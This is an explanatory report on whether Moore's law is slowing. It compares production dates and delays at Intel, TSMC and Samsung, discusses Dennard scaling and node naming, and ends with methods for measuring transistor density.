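# Is Moore's Law Slowing? Chip Production Delays and the Growth of Computation per Dollar

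## What Moore's law says and what could be slowing

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. Chipmakers print billions of them onto a piece of silicon and wire them into circuits that store data and do arithmetic. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, made the observation. It describes what engineers and companies have managed to do, and nothing in physics guarantees it.

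Whether the pace has slowed depends on what one measures. In *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, the chip analysts Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write that improvements in scaling, power and chip cost have "slowed to a crawl". But Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) find in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, have improved faster than Moore's law. Both can be right, because transistor size, cost and computing speed are separate quantities that moved together for decades and then diverged.

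### The claims of 1965 and 1975

Moore published the trend in April 1965, while directing research at Fairchild Semiconductor. He drew it as a line through only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the origins of his article.

Moore's original claim, which people often misremember, was about economics at least as much as size. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) tracked the number of components per circuit at which each component cost least. Adding components at first lowers the cost of each one, because the cost of the silicon and its package is spread over more of them. But a more complex circuit is more likely to contain a fault, so the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) drops, and past some point the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about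 50 components per circuit. That number had been roughly doubling every year, and Moore saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components by 1975. He also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level within five years.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by source. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase in components. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 combined. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, as designers stopped wasting area on isolation and wiring. Moore judged that this last source was nearly exhausted, with perhaps another factor of four left, so he expected growth to slow by the end of the decade to a doubling every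 two years, the rate now known as Moore's law.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* attributes the change to the industry's shift from dense memory chips to processors, but in his own text Moore attributes it to the packing limit. People also cite a third figure, 18 months, which comes from David House, an Intel executive who was talking about computer performance. Moore denied ever giving that figure, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*.

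### Four quantities under one name

The simplest version of Moore's law is about the number of transistors per chip. That number can rise without any increase in density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, because chips can also get larger. NVIDIA's chips have grown close to the largest area that the printing equipment can expose at once, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the company has since started joining several pieces of silicon, called dies, into one GPU. This increases the number of transistors per GPU without increasing density.

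The third quantity is cost per transistor. Intel's *Press Kit* includes it in the definition, saying that transistors double every two years "with minimal rise in cost". In *Moore's Law broken?*, the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson reports that Moore came to think density and cost were more important than the number of transistors per chip. Hutcheson also reports that in the 1990s Moore believed the law would fail if the cost of a given area of silicon rose by more than 30%. If that limit applies to one generation, a 30% rise would still cut the cost per transistor by 35%, because the same area would hold twice as many transistors.

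Finally, users notice performance. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* reports that the computing capacity of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009, faster than the two-year doubling of transistors. The number of transistors alone cannot explain the difference, much of which came from increased speed.

### Dennard scaling and its end

In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. The power that a switching transistor draws is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), times the square of the voltage, times the number of switches per second. Suppose that every dimension and the voltage fall by 30%:

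- capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value;
- voltage squared falls to 0.49;
- switching speed rises by 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43.

The product is 0.49, so each transistor draws about half the power. It also takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many transistors fit in the same space, each running 43% faster, with no change in the heat per square millimetre. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) calls this scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law to have lasted for decades, because a chip that kept gaining transistors without it would eventually melt.

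*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains why supply voltage, the weak point in scaling, could not keep falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, but some current leaks through even below it. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold drops, at a rate that depends on temperature but not on the transistor's size. Once leakage made up a significant part of a chip's power budget, designers could no longer lower the threshold freely, and lowering only the supply voltage saved energy but made the chip slower. Supply voltage barely fell from the 130-nanometre generation onward.

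If the voltage stays fixed instead, each transistor draws 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or the same power as before, on half the area. Heat per square millimetre therefore doubles with every generation. Cooling could not keep up, and clock speeds stopped rising (in 2007, according to Shape of Code).

Chips in the earlier period did not follow the theory exactly. Horowitz and colleagues show that supply voltage stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, and that power density rose about 30-fold over the years they studied, largely because designers raised clock frequencies faster than the transistors themselves improved. They also describe how parallelism can reduce power use, since two arithmetic units at half speed use less power than one at full speed. GPUs use this approach extensively. More transistors can still mean more arithmetic, mainly because they allow more units to work in parallel.

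### What a node name means

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as Intel's 18A or N3 from TSMC, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips that others design). Older nodes were named for a length, such as 130 nanometres. The journalist Samuel K. Moore writes in *The Node Is Nonsense* that through the 1970s and 1980s this number still matched both the gate length, which is the gap that current crosses inside a transistor, and half the spacing between neighbouring wires. Each generation cut these lengths by about 30%, which doubles transistor density.

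In the mid-1990s, the two dimensions stopped matching. Chipmakers shortened the gate faster than everything else to increase speed, so transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Later, gates nearly stopped shrinking while the numbers in the node names kept falling, so gates became longer than the names implied. Intel's 22 nm transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates, and IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology* gives a gate length of 15 nm for "7-nanometer" transistors. Intel dates the mismatch between node name and gate length to 1997.

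Today's node names do not even reliably rank chips by their dimensions. According to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), the Belgian research institute imec gives a spacing of 48 nm between gates and 22 nm between wires for the 2 nm class. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (2026) reports that gates are 50 nm apart on Intel's 18A, nominally 1.8 nm, but 45 nm apart on TSMC's N3, nominally 3 nm. A better guide to density is the gate spacing multiplied by the height of a standard cell, the small block of circuitry that designers use to build a chip.

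Node names still mark generations, but companies now also release yearly refinements of a node, such as N3E and N3P after N3, before the next full node. Cadence is the time from the start of volume production on one node to the start on the next at the same company, and it makes sense only if one counts full nodes.

### From trial runs to products on sale

"Production" covers several events that can happen a year or more apart. A new node begins with test chips, often with many different designs sharing one wafer, and then moves to risk production. Tom's Hardware's *Intel announces 18A process node has entered risk production* (2025) quotes Kevin O'Buckley, the head of Intel's foundry services, on this stage. Intel freezes the technology and then scales up from hundreds of units a day to hundreds of thousands. It runs full wafers of a single design but gives customers looser guarantees on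 yield than for a finished node, and customers mostly use the chips as engineering samples.

Volume production means making chips in quantity for sale. On advanced nodes it usually starts 12 to 24 months after risk production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's performance-enhanced 18A-P process enters risk production* (2026). Companies declare the start themselves. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, N2 volume production started that year "as planned", a statement that doesn't specify how many wafers count as volume. The chips then need packaging, testing and shipping. Intel announced risk production of 18A in April 2025, and the first PC chips on that node reached the market in early 2026, according to TrendForce (2026).

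Whether a node looks late can depend on which milestone is used. Comparing the date of one company's risk production with the date of a rival's volume production makes the first company look a year or two further ahead than it is. Intel's plan for "five nodes in four years" required only that each node be available for production, so the company could cancel volume manufacturing of one of them, 20A, and still claim the plan was on course.

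### Measuring computation and its price

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is how many of them a chip performs per second. The figure means little without the number format, or precision, which is how many bits represent each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16 and FP4 uses four. Using fewer bits makes each number less exact, but the circuits are smaller and the data takes up less memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the usual rule that halving the bits doubles the speed, though NVIDIA's B300, for example, runs about 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. They warn against trends that compare an old chip in FP16 with a new one in FP4. Huang's law, a popular measure of this sort, gives a growth estimate nearly double theirs.

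Computation per dollar, or price-performance, is a chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its purchase price. Peak FLOP/s is the theoretical maximum from the manufacturer's data. Real programs often fall short of this maximum, partly because memory cannot deliver numbers fast enough. But using it allows comparisons across two decades of hardware for which no common benchmark exists.

Some researchers state trends as annual growth and others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then

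doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 49% a year means g = 1.49, and 0.693 ÷ 0.399 gives about 1.7 years. A tenfold rise in ten years means g = 10^(1/10), or about 1.26, and 0.693 ÷ 0.230 gives about 3 years. Moore's two-year doubling corresponds to 41% a year. Small differences in doubling time compound quickly: over a decade, doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by 32, and doubling every three years by only 10.

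### How density, cost and computation fit together

Moore split the growth of 1959–1975 into factors that multiply. The same method works for computation per dollar:

FLOP/s per dollar = (transistors per mm²) × (FLOP/s per transistor) ÷ (dollars per mm²)

The transistors and the square millimetres cancel, so the equation is true by definition. The first term is transistor density. The second is how much arithmetic each transistor contributes, which depends on clock speed, number format and how much of the chip the designers devote to arithmetic. The third is the chip's price per square millimetre.

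The table starts from an invented chip of 800 mm² that holds 80 billion transistors, performs 800 trillion FLOP/s and costs $20,000. It then shows three versions of the chip that might follow two years later.

| Case | Transistors per mm² | FLOP/s per transistor | Dollars per mm² | FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chip | 100 million | 10,000 | 25 | 40 billion |
| Dennard scaling holds | 200 million | 14,000 | 25 | 112 billion |
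| Density slows, design improves | 120 million | 20,000 | 30 | 80 billion |
| Density doubles, price doubles | 200 million | 10,000 | 50 | 40 billion |

In the third row, density grows by only 20% in two years, far less than Moore's law predicts, yet computation per dollar doubles. In the fourth row, density grows exactly as Moore's law predicts, but computation per dollar does not increase. However, if the third row's doubling of FLOP/s per transistor came entirely from switching from FP16 to FP8, a buyer whose work needs FP16 would still get 40 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

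The cost claim matters because dividing dollars per mm² by transistors per mm² gives the price per transistor. In Hutcheson's pessimistic case, inflation of 4% a year compounds to 8.2% over two years while density rises only 7%, so each transistor becomes about 1% more expensive. Computation per dollar could then rise only if FLOP/s per transistor rose or the seller cut its margin. Margins matter because the equation uses the price a customer pays, which covers memory, packaging and profit as well as silicon, so a chip's price can rise in the same year that its production cost falls.

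## Production dates at Intel, TSMC and Samsung

Only Intel, TSMC and Samsung can make the most advanced chips. All three started mass production of 2 nm-class chips between mid-2025 and December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. Their start dates for earlier nodes differ far more. Because transistors per chip have usually doubled with each new node, the time between nodes is a simple first test of whether Moore's law has slowed.

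### Slips and longer intervals

Here, "delay" can mean either that a company missed a date it had announced or that it planned a longer interval between nodes and kept to the plan.

Missed dates and longer intervals between nodes often go together, but they don't have to. If a company brings out every node six months late, the interval between nodes is still as planned, so its long-run pace hasn't changed. A company can also slow down without missing a date. *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026) reports that A14, TSMC's next full node, is "developing as planned". Yet A14 may arrive three years after the node before it. The pace of Moore's law depends only on the interval between nodes, so delays matter when they lengthen it.

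In July 2015 Intel moved its 10 nm node back by about a year, and its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors on an earnings call that "our cadence today is closer to 2.5 years than two". He presented the longer interval as something customers wanted, saying they had told Intel that predictability was as important as being at the leading edge, according to SiliconANGLE (2015). Intel then missed the new 10 nm date as well.

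### Intel's two-year rhythm and the late 14 nm node

Intel began production on a new node every two years from 1999 to 2011, starting with 180 nm in 1999 and 130 nm in 2001 and reaching 22 nm in 2011 (Shilov, 2018, *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*). Intel planned its products around this schedule in a scheme called tick-tock. One year it moved an existing processor design to a new node, and the next year it introduced a new design on the same node.

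The delays began with 14 nm, which Intel had planned to start producing in the last quarter of 2013. That October, Krzanich postponed production by a quarter because of defect density, the number of flaws in a given area of wafer, as The Register's *Krzanich* (2013) reports. To reduce defects, engineers add a group of fixes, sometimes six or seven at once, and run wafers through to see whether yield improves. This time it improved less than they needed. Krzanich called the delay a "small blip in the schedule", according to TechSpot. But the first 14 nm chips did not go on sale until the last quarter of 2014, two and a half years after the second-quarter 2012 date that AnandTech gives for 22 nm.

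Krzanich's cadence figure also matches the production dates. Intel went from 32 nm in 2009 to 14 nm in 2014, two steps in five years, or an average of 2.5 years per step.

| Intel node | Date first announced | Start of volume production | First product on sale | Years since last full node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 nm | – | 2011 | Q2 2012 | 2 |
| 14 nm | Q4 2013 | 2014 | Q4 2014 | 3 |
| 10 nm | late 2016 | 2019 | 2019 (a few chips in 2018) | 5 |
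| 7 nm, renamed Intel 4 | 2019 | 2023 | December 2023 | 4 |
| 20A | 2024 | cancelled | none | – |
| 18A | 2025 | late 2025 | early 2026 | 2 |
| 14A | – | 2028 (plan) | – | 3 (plan) |

The intervals are differences between whole calendar years, so any one could be off by several months. Rounding has less effect on the averages given later.

### The repeated slips of 10 nm

Intel first planned to start volume production of 10 nm chips in late 2016. In July 2015, it announced a delay to the second half of 2017, with Cannon Lake as the first product. Intel filled the gap with a third generation of 14 nm processors, Kaby Lake, and so ended its original tick-tock schedule.

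In January 2018 Intel confirmed that it was shipping Cannon Lake in small numbers but refused to say who was buying the chips. Three months later Krzanich moved volume production from the second half of 2018 to an unspecified time in 2019. He said yields were improving more slowly than Intel had expected. By January 2019 Intel was promising 10 nm PC chips for the end of that year and server chips for early 2020, according to The Register (2019). The PC chips arrived in 2019, but the server chips were delayed further. In its results for the second quarter of 2020, Intel (2020) planned them for the end of that year.

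Intel's 10 nm process entered volume production five years after its 14 nm process. Intel had originally planned a gap of about two years, and delays added about three more.

### Why 10 nm was so hard

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. For 10 nm, Intel used light with a wavelength of 193 nm, which is too long to print the finest lines in a single exposure. Multi-patterning gets around this by splitting a dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them one after another. According to CDRinfo, 10 nm was expected in 2015 to need triple patterning on three to five layers of wiring, while earlier nodes had needed only double patterning. By April 2018, Krzanich was describing features that took four, five or six exposures.

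Intel also relied on self-aligned quad patterning. In this method, engineers print a line, coat its sides with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two thinner lines. Doing this twice turns one line into four. An Intel executive called the method complex and time-consuming, according to MacSurfer.

Extra steps lower yield because the losses multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each exposure comes out right on 99% of chips and that a chip has ten critical layers. With one exposure per layer, about 90% of chips come out right (0.99^10). With six exposures per layer, about 55% do (0.99^60). Each exposure also takes time on expensive machines.

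The solution was extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of only 13.5 nm and can print many of these layers in a single exposure. Intel didn't consider EUV ready and saved it for 7 nm. According to DVHardware, Krzanich told analysts that 10 nm had yield problems because it was the last node without EUV.

The lack of EUV can't be the whole explanation, because the first version of TSMC's N7 didn't use it either, and TSMC was starting volume production of that version in the same month that Intel postponed 10 nm to 2019. Intel was also aiming for 2.7 times the density of its 14 nm node, while a new node normally aims for about double. Krzanich admitted that the company "bit off a little too much", as quoted in Warp2Search's *Intel outlines its struggles with 10-nm chip production*. In July 2018, after Krzanich had resigned, Intel's technology chief, Murthy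 Renduchintala, also blamed very aggressive density scaling, according to MacSurfer's *Intel Claims Progress on 10nm Yields But Pushes back Release Schedule*. The Register also blames Intel's choices for the metal wiring, and reports that the company eventually started over with a more workable approach.

The whole industry therefore had difficulty printing ever finer lines, but much of Intel's delay came from its own decisions.

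### The 7 nm delay and five nodes in four years

In 2015 Intel still hoped to return to a two-year cadence after 10 nm, which would have put 7 nm in volume production in 2019. In July 2020, with 10 nm only just established, Intel announced that its 7 nm processors would be about six months later than planned and that yield was about twelve months behind its internal target. The difference suggests that the schedule had some slack. *Intel shares dive on continued manufacturing woes* reports that Bob Swan, then Intel's chief executive, blamed a "defect mode" in the process that had lowered yield. He now expected the first 7 nm PC chip in late 2022 or early 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2020).

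Even that date was too early. Intel renamed the node Intel 4, and the first PC processor to use it, Meteor Lake, went on sale in December 2023. The node was late even though EUV had removed the cause Krzanich gave for the 10 nm delay.

Pat Gelsinger, who replaced Swan in 2021, promised to catch up by completing "five nodes in four years": Intel 7, Intel 4, Intel 3, 20A and 18A. The slogan overstated the pace, because only Intel 4 and 18A were full nodes that reached customers. Intel 7 was a refined and renamed 10 nm, Intel 3 refined Intel 4, and Intel never sold a product made on 20A. Intel's pace still recovered, since 18A followed Intel 4 by about two years, the first interval that short since 22 nm.

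Intel planned to introduce two new techniques together in its 20A node. One is the gate-all-around transistor, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. Older FinFET transistors have a gate on only three sides and leak more current. The other is backside power delivery, which moves the power wires to the back of the wafer and frees space on the front for signals. In 2023 Intel showed a wafer of Arrow Lake processors made on 20A and promised the chips for 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel announces cancellation of 20A process node for Arrow Lake*. In September 2024 Intel dropped the node and turned to outside manufacturers for most of Arrow Lake.

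In *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A*, Intel vice president Sell (2024) writes that the company canceled its 20A process because 18A was already doing so well that engineers could move to it early. Intel's chief financial officer said the decision also saved about $500 million, according to TweakTown's *Intel cancels its 20A process node for Arrow Lake*. Later statements about yield make Sell's explanation look incomplete.

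### How good are the yields on 18A?

Sell gave a defect density for 18A of less than 0.40 per square centimetre in September 2024. A simple model turns this into a yield. If flaws fall at random, the share of chips with none is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With D at 0.40, a chip of 1 cm² would yield 67%. A chip of 8 cm², about the size of the largest GPU dies, would yield only 4% unless its designers included spare circuits that could take over from faulty ones.

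Lip-Bu Tan, who became Intel's chief executive in March 2025, has since said that yields on 18A were very poor when he took over and have now reached 70%, according to 快科技's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70%* (2026), a Chinese report from November. "Very poor" in 2025 is hard to reconcile with "yielding well" in 2024, but they could both be true if most of the failures had causes other than random flaws. A chip can also fail because the process prints some structure badly every time, or because the chip runs too slowly to sell, and defect density doesn't count either kind of failure.

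Tan didn't say which chips the 70% refers to or what counts as working. A working chip could be one that passes basic electrical tests, one that also reaches its target speed and power, or one that Intel can sell. The chip's size also matters, because a 70% yield implies 0.36 defects per square centimetre on a 1 cm² chip but 0.71 on a 0.5 cm² chip.

A higher figure, 85%, had circulated in July. TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) takes it from a report by the investment bank KeyBanc that reached the press through internet users. On the same chip, 70% would mean more than twice as many defects as 85%. Tan's figure is the better one to use because it is later and comes from inside the company. Yield rose by either figure. Intel also cut the cost of making 18A products by 40%, according to *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026).

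The start date needs similarly careful interpretation. Intel began volume production of 18A in November 2025, but on development lines in Oregon rather than in its new Arizona factory, and Tom's Hardware described volumes in 2026 as still insignificant. Intel does not expect world-class yields before 2027. According to Intel (2026), the first server chip on the node, Xeon 6+, launched in the second quarter of 2026, and the improved 18A-P version had entered risk production on schedule by then.

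### The plan for 14A

Intel's next full node is 14A. In July 2026 the company scheduled risk production of its own chips for the second half of 2027 and volume production for 2028. TechNews' *亮眼獲利提供充沛資金，英特爾提前 intel 14A 製程於 2028 年量產對抗台積電* (2026) describes the 2028 date as earlier than the previous one, while Shilov's *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028 as its sales rise* (2026) describes the node as on track.

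In December Intel confirmed the 2027 date for risk production on 14A, according to 快科技's *英特尔14A制程计划公布* (2026). It had released version 0.9 of the design kit, the files customers need to design chips for the node, in October and expected to release version 1.0 soon. Intel's finance chief had claimed in the summer that defects on 14A were falling faster than on any node since 22 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*.

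Volume production usually follows risk production by 12 to 24 months, so if risk production starts in the second half of 2027, volume production would start in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, and more likely in 2029. Intel has now met its date for one full node, after missing its dates for 14 nm, 10 nm and 7 nm. This is some reason to expect volume production in 2028, but it is still uncertain.

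### TSMC's record

TSMC has had nothing like the 10 nm delay. Its intervals have still grown.

| TSMC node | Date first announced | Start of volume production | First product on sale | Years since last full node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | – | April 2018 | 2018 | – |
| N5 | – | about Q2 2020 | 2020 | 2 |
| N3 | 2022 (at a two-year cadence) | December 2022 | September 2023 | 2.6 (about 3 by shipments) |
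| N2 | 2025 | December 2025 | 2026 | 3 |
| A16 | 2026 | around the end of 2026 | about late 2027 | refinement of N2 |
| A14 | 2028 | 2028 (plan) | – | 2 to 3 (plan) |

TSMC started high-volume production of 7 nm (N7) chips in April 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*. N5 followed two years later, as TSMC intended.

TSMC tries to keep to a two-year cadence, but N3 took longer. Gwennap, in *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait*, expected the first N3 production chips in the second quarter of 2023, three years after those on N5. TSMC held a ceremony to mark volume production at the end of December 2022, which makes the interval about 2.6 years. Gwennap's later date matters more to buyers, because the first product with a 3 nm TSMC chip, Apple's iPhone 15 Pro, went on sale in September 2023, nearly nine months after the ceremony.

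Gwennap warned that plans for 2 nm could easily slip as well, because TSMC was changing to gate-all-around transistors at that node. TSMC had planned to ship 2 nm chips in 2025 and slipped only slightly, starting volume production that December, too late for products to go on sale that year. It started at two factories at once, which rarely happens, to meet demand for chips ranging from Apple's phone processors to AMD's server processors.

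TSMC's next process, A16, is an improved N2 with backside power delivery rather than a full node. It most benefits large, power-hungry chips such as those for AI. According to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), TSMC describes A16 as ready for production in 2026 and expects to start high-volume manufacturing around the end of the year. The first chips should appear about a year later because the timing depends on customers' product plans, which is why Design & Reuse's *TSMC outlines advanced process roadmap through 2029* lists A16 under 2027. NVIDIA is reportedly the first customer.

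Most other customers will stay on versions of N2 until A14. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, has scheduled A14 for commercial production in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026). Risk production is due in 2027. *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the node is developing faster than N2 did at the same stage. Because commercial production could start at any time in 2028, A14 will follow N2 by two to three years.

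### Samsung's early start at 3 nm

Samsung was the first company to make gate-all-around transistors, on its SF3E node in 2022, three years before Intel and TSMC. Gwennap, however, described Samsung's 3 nm node as having slipped into 2023. The dates may differ because SF3E had low, unpredictable yields and customers used it for little besides specialised chips for cryptocurrency mining. The more mature SF3 also had few users outside Samsung.

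| Samsung node | Date first announced | Start of volume production | First product on sale | Years since last full node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm (SF3E, later SF3) | – | 2022 | cryptocurrency mining chips | – |
| SF2 | 2025 | mid-2025 | phone processors | 3 (if it is a new node) |
| SF1.4 | 2027 | 2027 or 2029 (plan) | – | 2 or 4 (plan) |

Samsung's fastest chips still come from 4 nm nodes with the older FinFET transistors. Its priority is to reduce defects. Tom's Hardware suggests that some may occur because Samsung hasn't used pellicles with its EUV machines. A pellicle is a thin, transparent film that keeps particles off the mask. Without one, a particle on the mask can print the same flaw repeatedly, and such flaws matter more as features shrink.

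SF2 entered production around mid-2025, in the year Samsung had announced, but whether it counts as a 2 nm node is disputed. Tom's Hardware notes that one could call it a renamed SF3P, an improved version of the 3 nm process. Samsung's goals for 2026 lend this view some support. They centre on a second generation, SF2P, and on an improved 4 nm process, which suggests that few customers adopted the first SF2. Neither point proves that SF2 and SF3P are the same process, and only measurements of the chips could settle that. If SF2 is a new node, Samsung took three years between full nodes, the same as TSMC, but if it is a refinement of 3 nm, Samsung has not brought out a full node since 2022.

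The production date for Samsung's next process, SF1.4, is uncertain. Tom's Hardware gives 2027, which would put Samsung ahead of both rivals. But the Korean press had already reported from Samsung's foundry forum in July 2025 that SF1.4 had been delayed to 2029. The later date fits better with Samsung's focus on yield and its plans for two new versions of SF2 in 2027.

### Average cadence before and after 2014

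The average interval is the time between the first and last node in a series, divided by the number of steps between them.

| Company | Nodes | Period | Steps | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 180 nm to 22 nm | 1999–2011 | 6 | 2.0 years |
| Intel | 14 nm to 18A | 2014–2025 | 3 | 3.7 years |
| TSMC | before 2014 | – | – | about 2 years |
| TSMC | 16 nm to N2 | 2015–2025 | 5 | 2.1 years |
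| TSMC | N7 to N2 | 2018–2025 | 3 | 2.6 years |
| Samsung | 14 nm to SF2 | 2015–2025 | 5 | 2.0 years |
| Samsung | 3 nm to SF2 | 2022–2025 | 1 | 3 years |

Intel's average time between nodes nearly doubled. If 14A arrives in 2028, the average since 2014 will fall only slightly, to 3.5 years. The result depends on which nodes one counts. If Intel 7 and Intel 3 count as full nodes, as they did in Intel's slogan, there have been five steps since 2014 at an average of 2.2 years each, which is hardly any slowdown.

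TSMC's early figure is less exact than Intel's. Handel Jones, head of the consultancy International Business Strategies, told Nikkei Asia in *The great nanometer chip race* that TSMC used to bring out new technology every two years and now takes three. He blamed cost and thought the interval might grow further. AnandTech's 2015 account suggests that the earlier period was less regular. Both TSMC's and Samsung's customers stayed on 28 nm longer than expected because transistors at 20 nm leaked too much current, so a two-year figure for Samsung before 2014 would be misleading.

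Neither TSMC nor Samsung appears to have slowed over the whole period since 2015, though new nodes did not arrive at even intervals. In July 2015 some of TSMC's customers were still waiting for 16 nm chips, and by April 2018 the company had moved through 10 nm and started on 7 nm. Since N5 in 2020, it has taken close to three years per node.

### Was the slowdown mainly Intel's?

Defenders of Moore's law can use these figures to argue that Intel fell behind schedule while the rest of the industry kept advancing. Intel's delays explain much of the pessimism about the law, because Intel was the leader and drew the most attention. TSMC then overtook Intel, and customers who needed the best transistors could buy them from TSMC.

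A fairer test measures the time between leading-edge processes, whichever company held the lead. Intel led with 14 nm in 2014. TSMC followed with N7, roughly comparable to Intel's 10 nm, in 2018, then N5 in 2020, N3 in 2022 and N2 in 2025. These four steps took eleven years, an average of 2.75 years each, compared with 2.0 years when Intel led between 1999 and 2011.

The leading edge slowed by about nine months per node, while Intel slowed by about twenty. By this measure, a little under half of Intel's slowdown was industry-wide, and the rest was specific to Intel. TSMC moved quickly between nodes from 2015 to 2018 partly because it was catching up with Intel, and it slowed once it took the lead.

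Nikkei Asia reports another sign of a slowdown, which is that followers are catching up with leaders. Intel's lead over SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, fell from at least four or five years to about three. Hutcheson, the analyst who reported Moore's later views, told Nikkei Asia that others catch up once the fastest runner cannot go any faster. This is weaker evidence than the production dates of the most advanced chips, because Intel was having its own problems and SMIC had heavy state support.

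The estimate of 2.75 years depends on how nodes are matched across companies. If N7 was somewhat less dense than Intel's planned 10 nm, the leading edge slowed more than this estimate implies, and Intel's own problems explain a smaller share of the slowdown. Either way, part of the slowdown was probably industry-wide, because TSMC's last two intervals were also longer than two years, even though it has had no failure comparable to Intel's 10 nm.

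### Gelsinger's three years

In a 2023 talk at MIT, Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, conceded that "we're probably doubling effectively closer to every three years", according to EMSNow's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*. He had often called Moore's law "alive and well".

Gelsinger's figure of three years was optimistic for Intel, whose two most recent full nodes had taken five years and four years. But he was talking about doublings of transistors, and a node can bring more than one doubling. Intel's 10 nm node arrived five years after its 14 nm node and aimed for 2.7 times the density. If Intel fully met that target, the doubling time was 5 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.7, or about 3.5 years, which is closer to Gelsinger's figure. Three years better describes the leading edge as a whole.

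In the same answer, Gelsinger predicted a chip with a trillion transistors by 2030. The largest package at the time held about 100 billion. A tenfold rise in seven years means a doubling every 2.1 years, almost exactly the rate of Moore's law. This is consistent with the rest of his answer because he expected much of the growth to come from stacking and joining several pieces of silicon in one package, and a buyer still has to pay for every piece.

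### What the dates leave out

Samsung has the earliest production date for 2 nm, followed by Intel and then TSMC. Commercially, the order was close to the reverse. Samsung's node found limited use, Intel started on development lines, and TSMC opened two full factories for a long list of customers. The dates don't reflect these differences because each company applies its own standard for volume production.

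Node dates also don't measure how much each node improves on the last. TSMC's plans for 2025 to 2029 include N2, N2P, A16, N2U, A14, A13 and A12, but only N2 and A14 are full nodes, and even full nodes now bring smaller gains. N3 took about three years and, by Gwennap's account, multiplied the density of logic circuits by 1.6 instead of the usual two. At that rate density doubles every 4.4 years, a much sharper slowdown than the dates alone show.

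## Transistor density: projections and measured chips

A fair test of Moore's law has to combine the time between nodes with the density gain from each one. The gains are harder to establish than the dates. For TSMC's N5 alone, Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* lists figures from 134 to more than 180 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm², the unit used below).

### Cells, memory and whole chips

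Engineers can calculate density from the dimensions of standard cells, from the area of a memory cell, or by dividing a finished chip's transistor count by its area.

The size of a standard cell depends on its height and on the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next. In *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, Mark Bohr of Intel proposed a formula for transistor density that uses two common cells. The NAND gate is a basic logic block with four transistors, and the scan flip-flop is a much larger block that holds one bit between steps of a calculation.

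density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors ÷ NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors ÷ flip-flop area)

The weights reflect the ratio of small to large cells in a typical design. For N5, Angstronomics took the dimensions from electron-microscope images of Apple's A15 phone chip, which show a gate pitch of 51 nm and a cell height of 210 nm. A NAND gate is three gate pitches wide, so its four transistors occupy 3 × 51 × 210 = 32,130 nm², a density of 124.5 MTr/mm². A flip-flop with 32 transistors is 19 pitches wide, which gives 157.3 MTr/mm². The weighted average is 137.6 MTr/mm².

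Bohr's formula leaves out memory, and he recommended that companies publish a separate figure for it because its share varies widely between chips. This memory is SRAM (static random-access memory), fast memory built into the processor chip and used mostly as cache. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit. On N5, the densest cell occupies 0.021 µm², which works out to 286 MTr/mm², twice the density of the logic.

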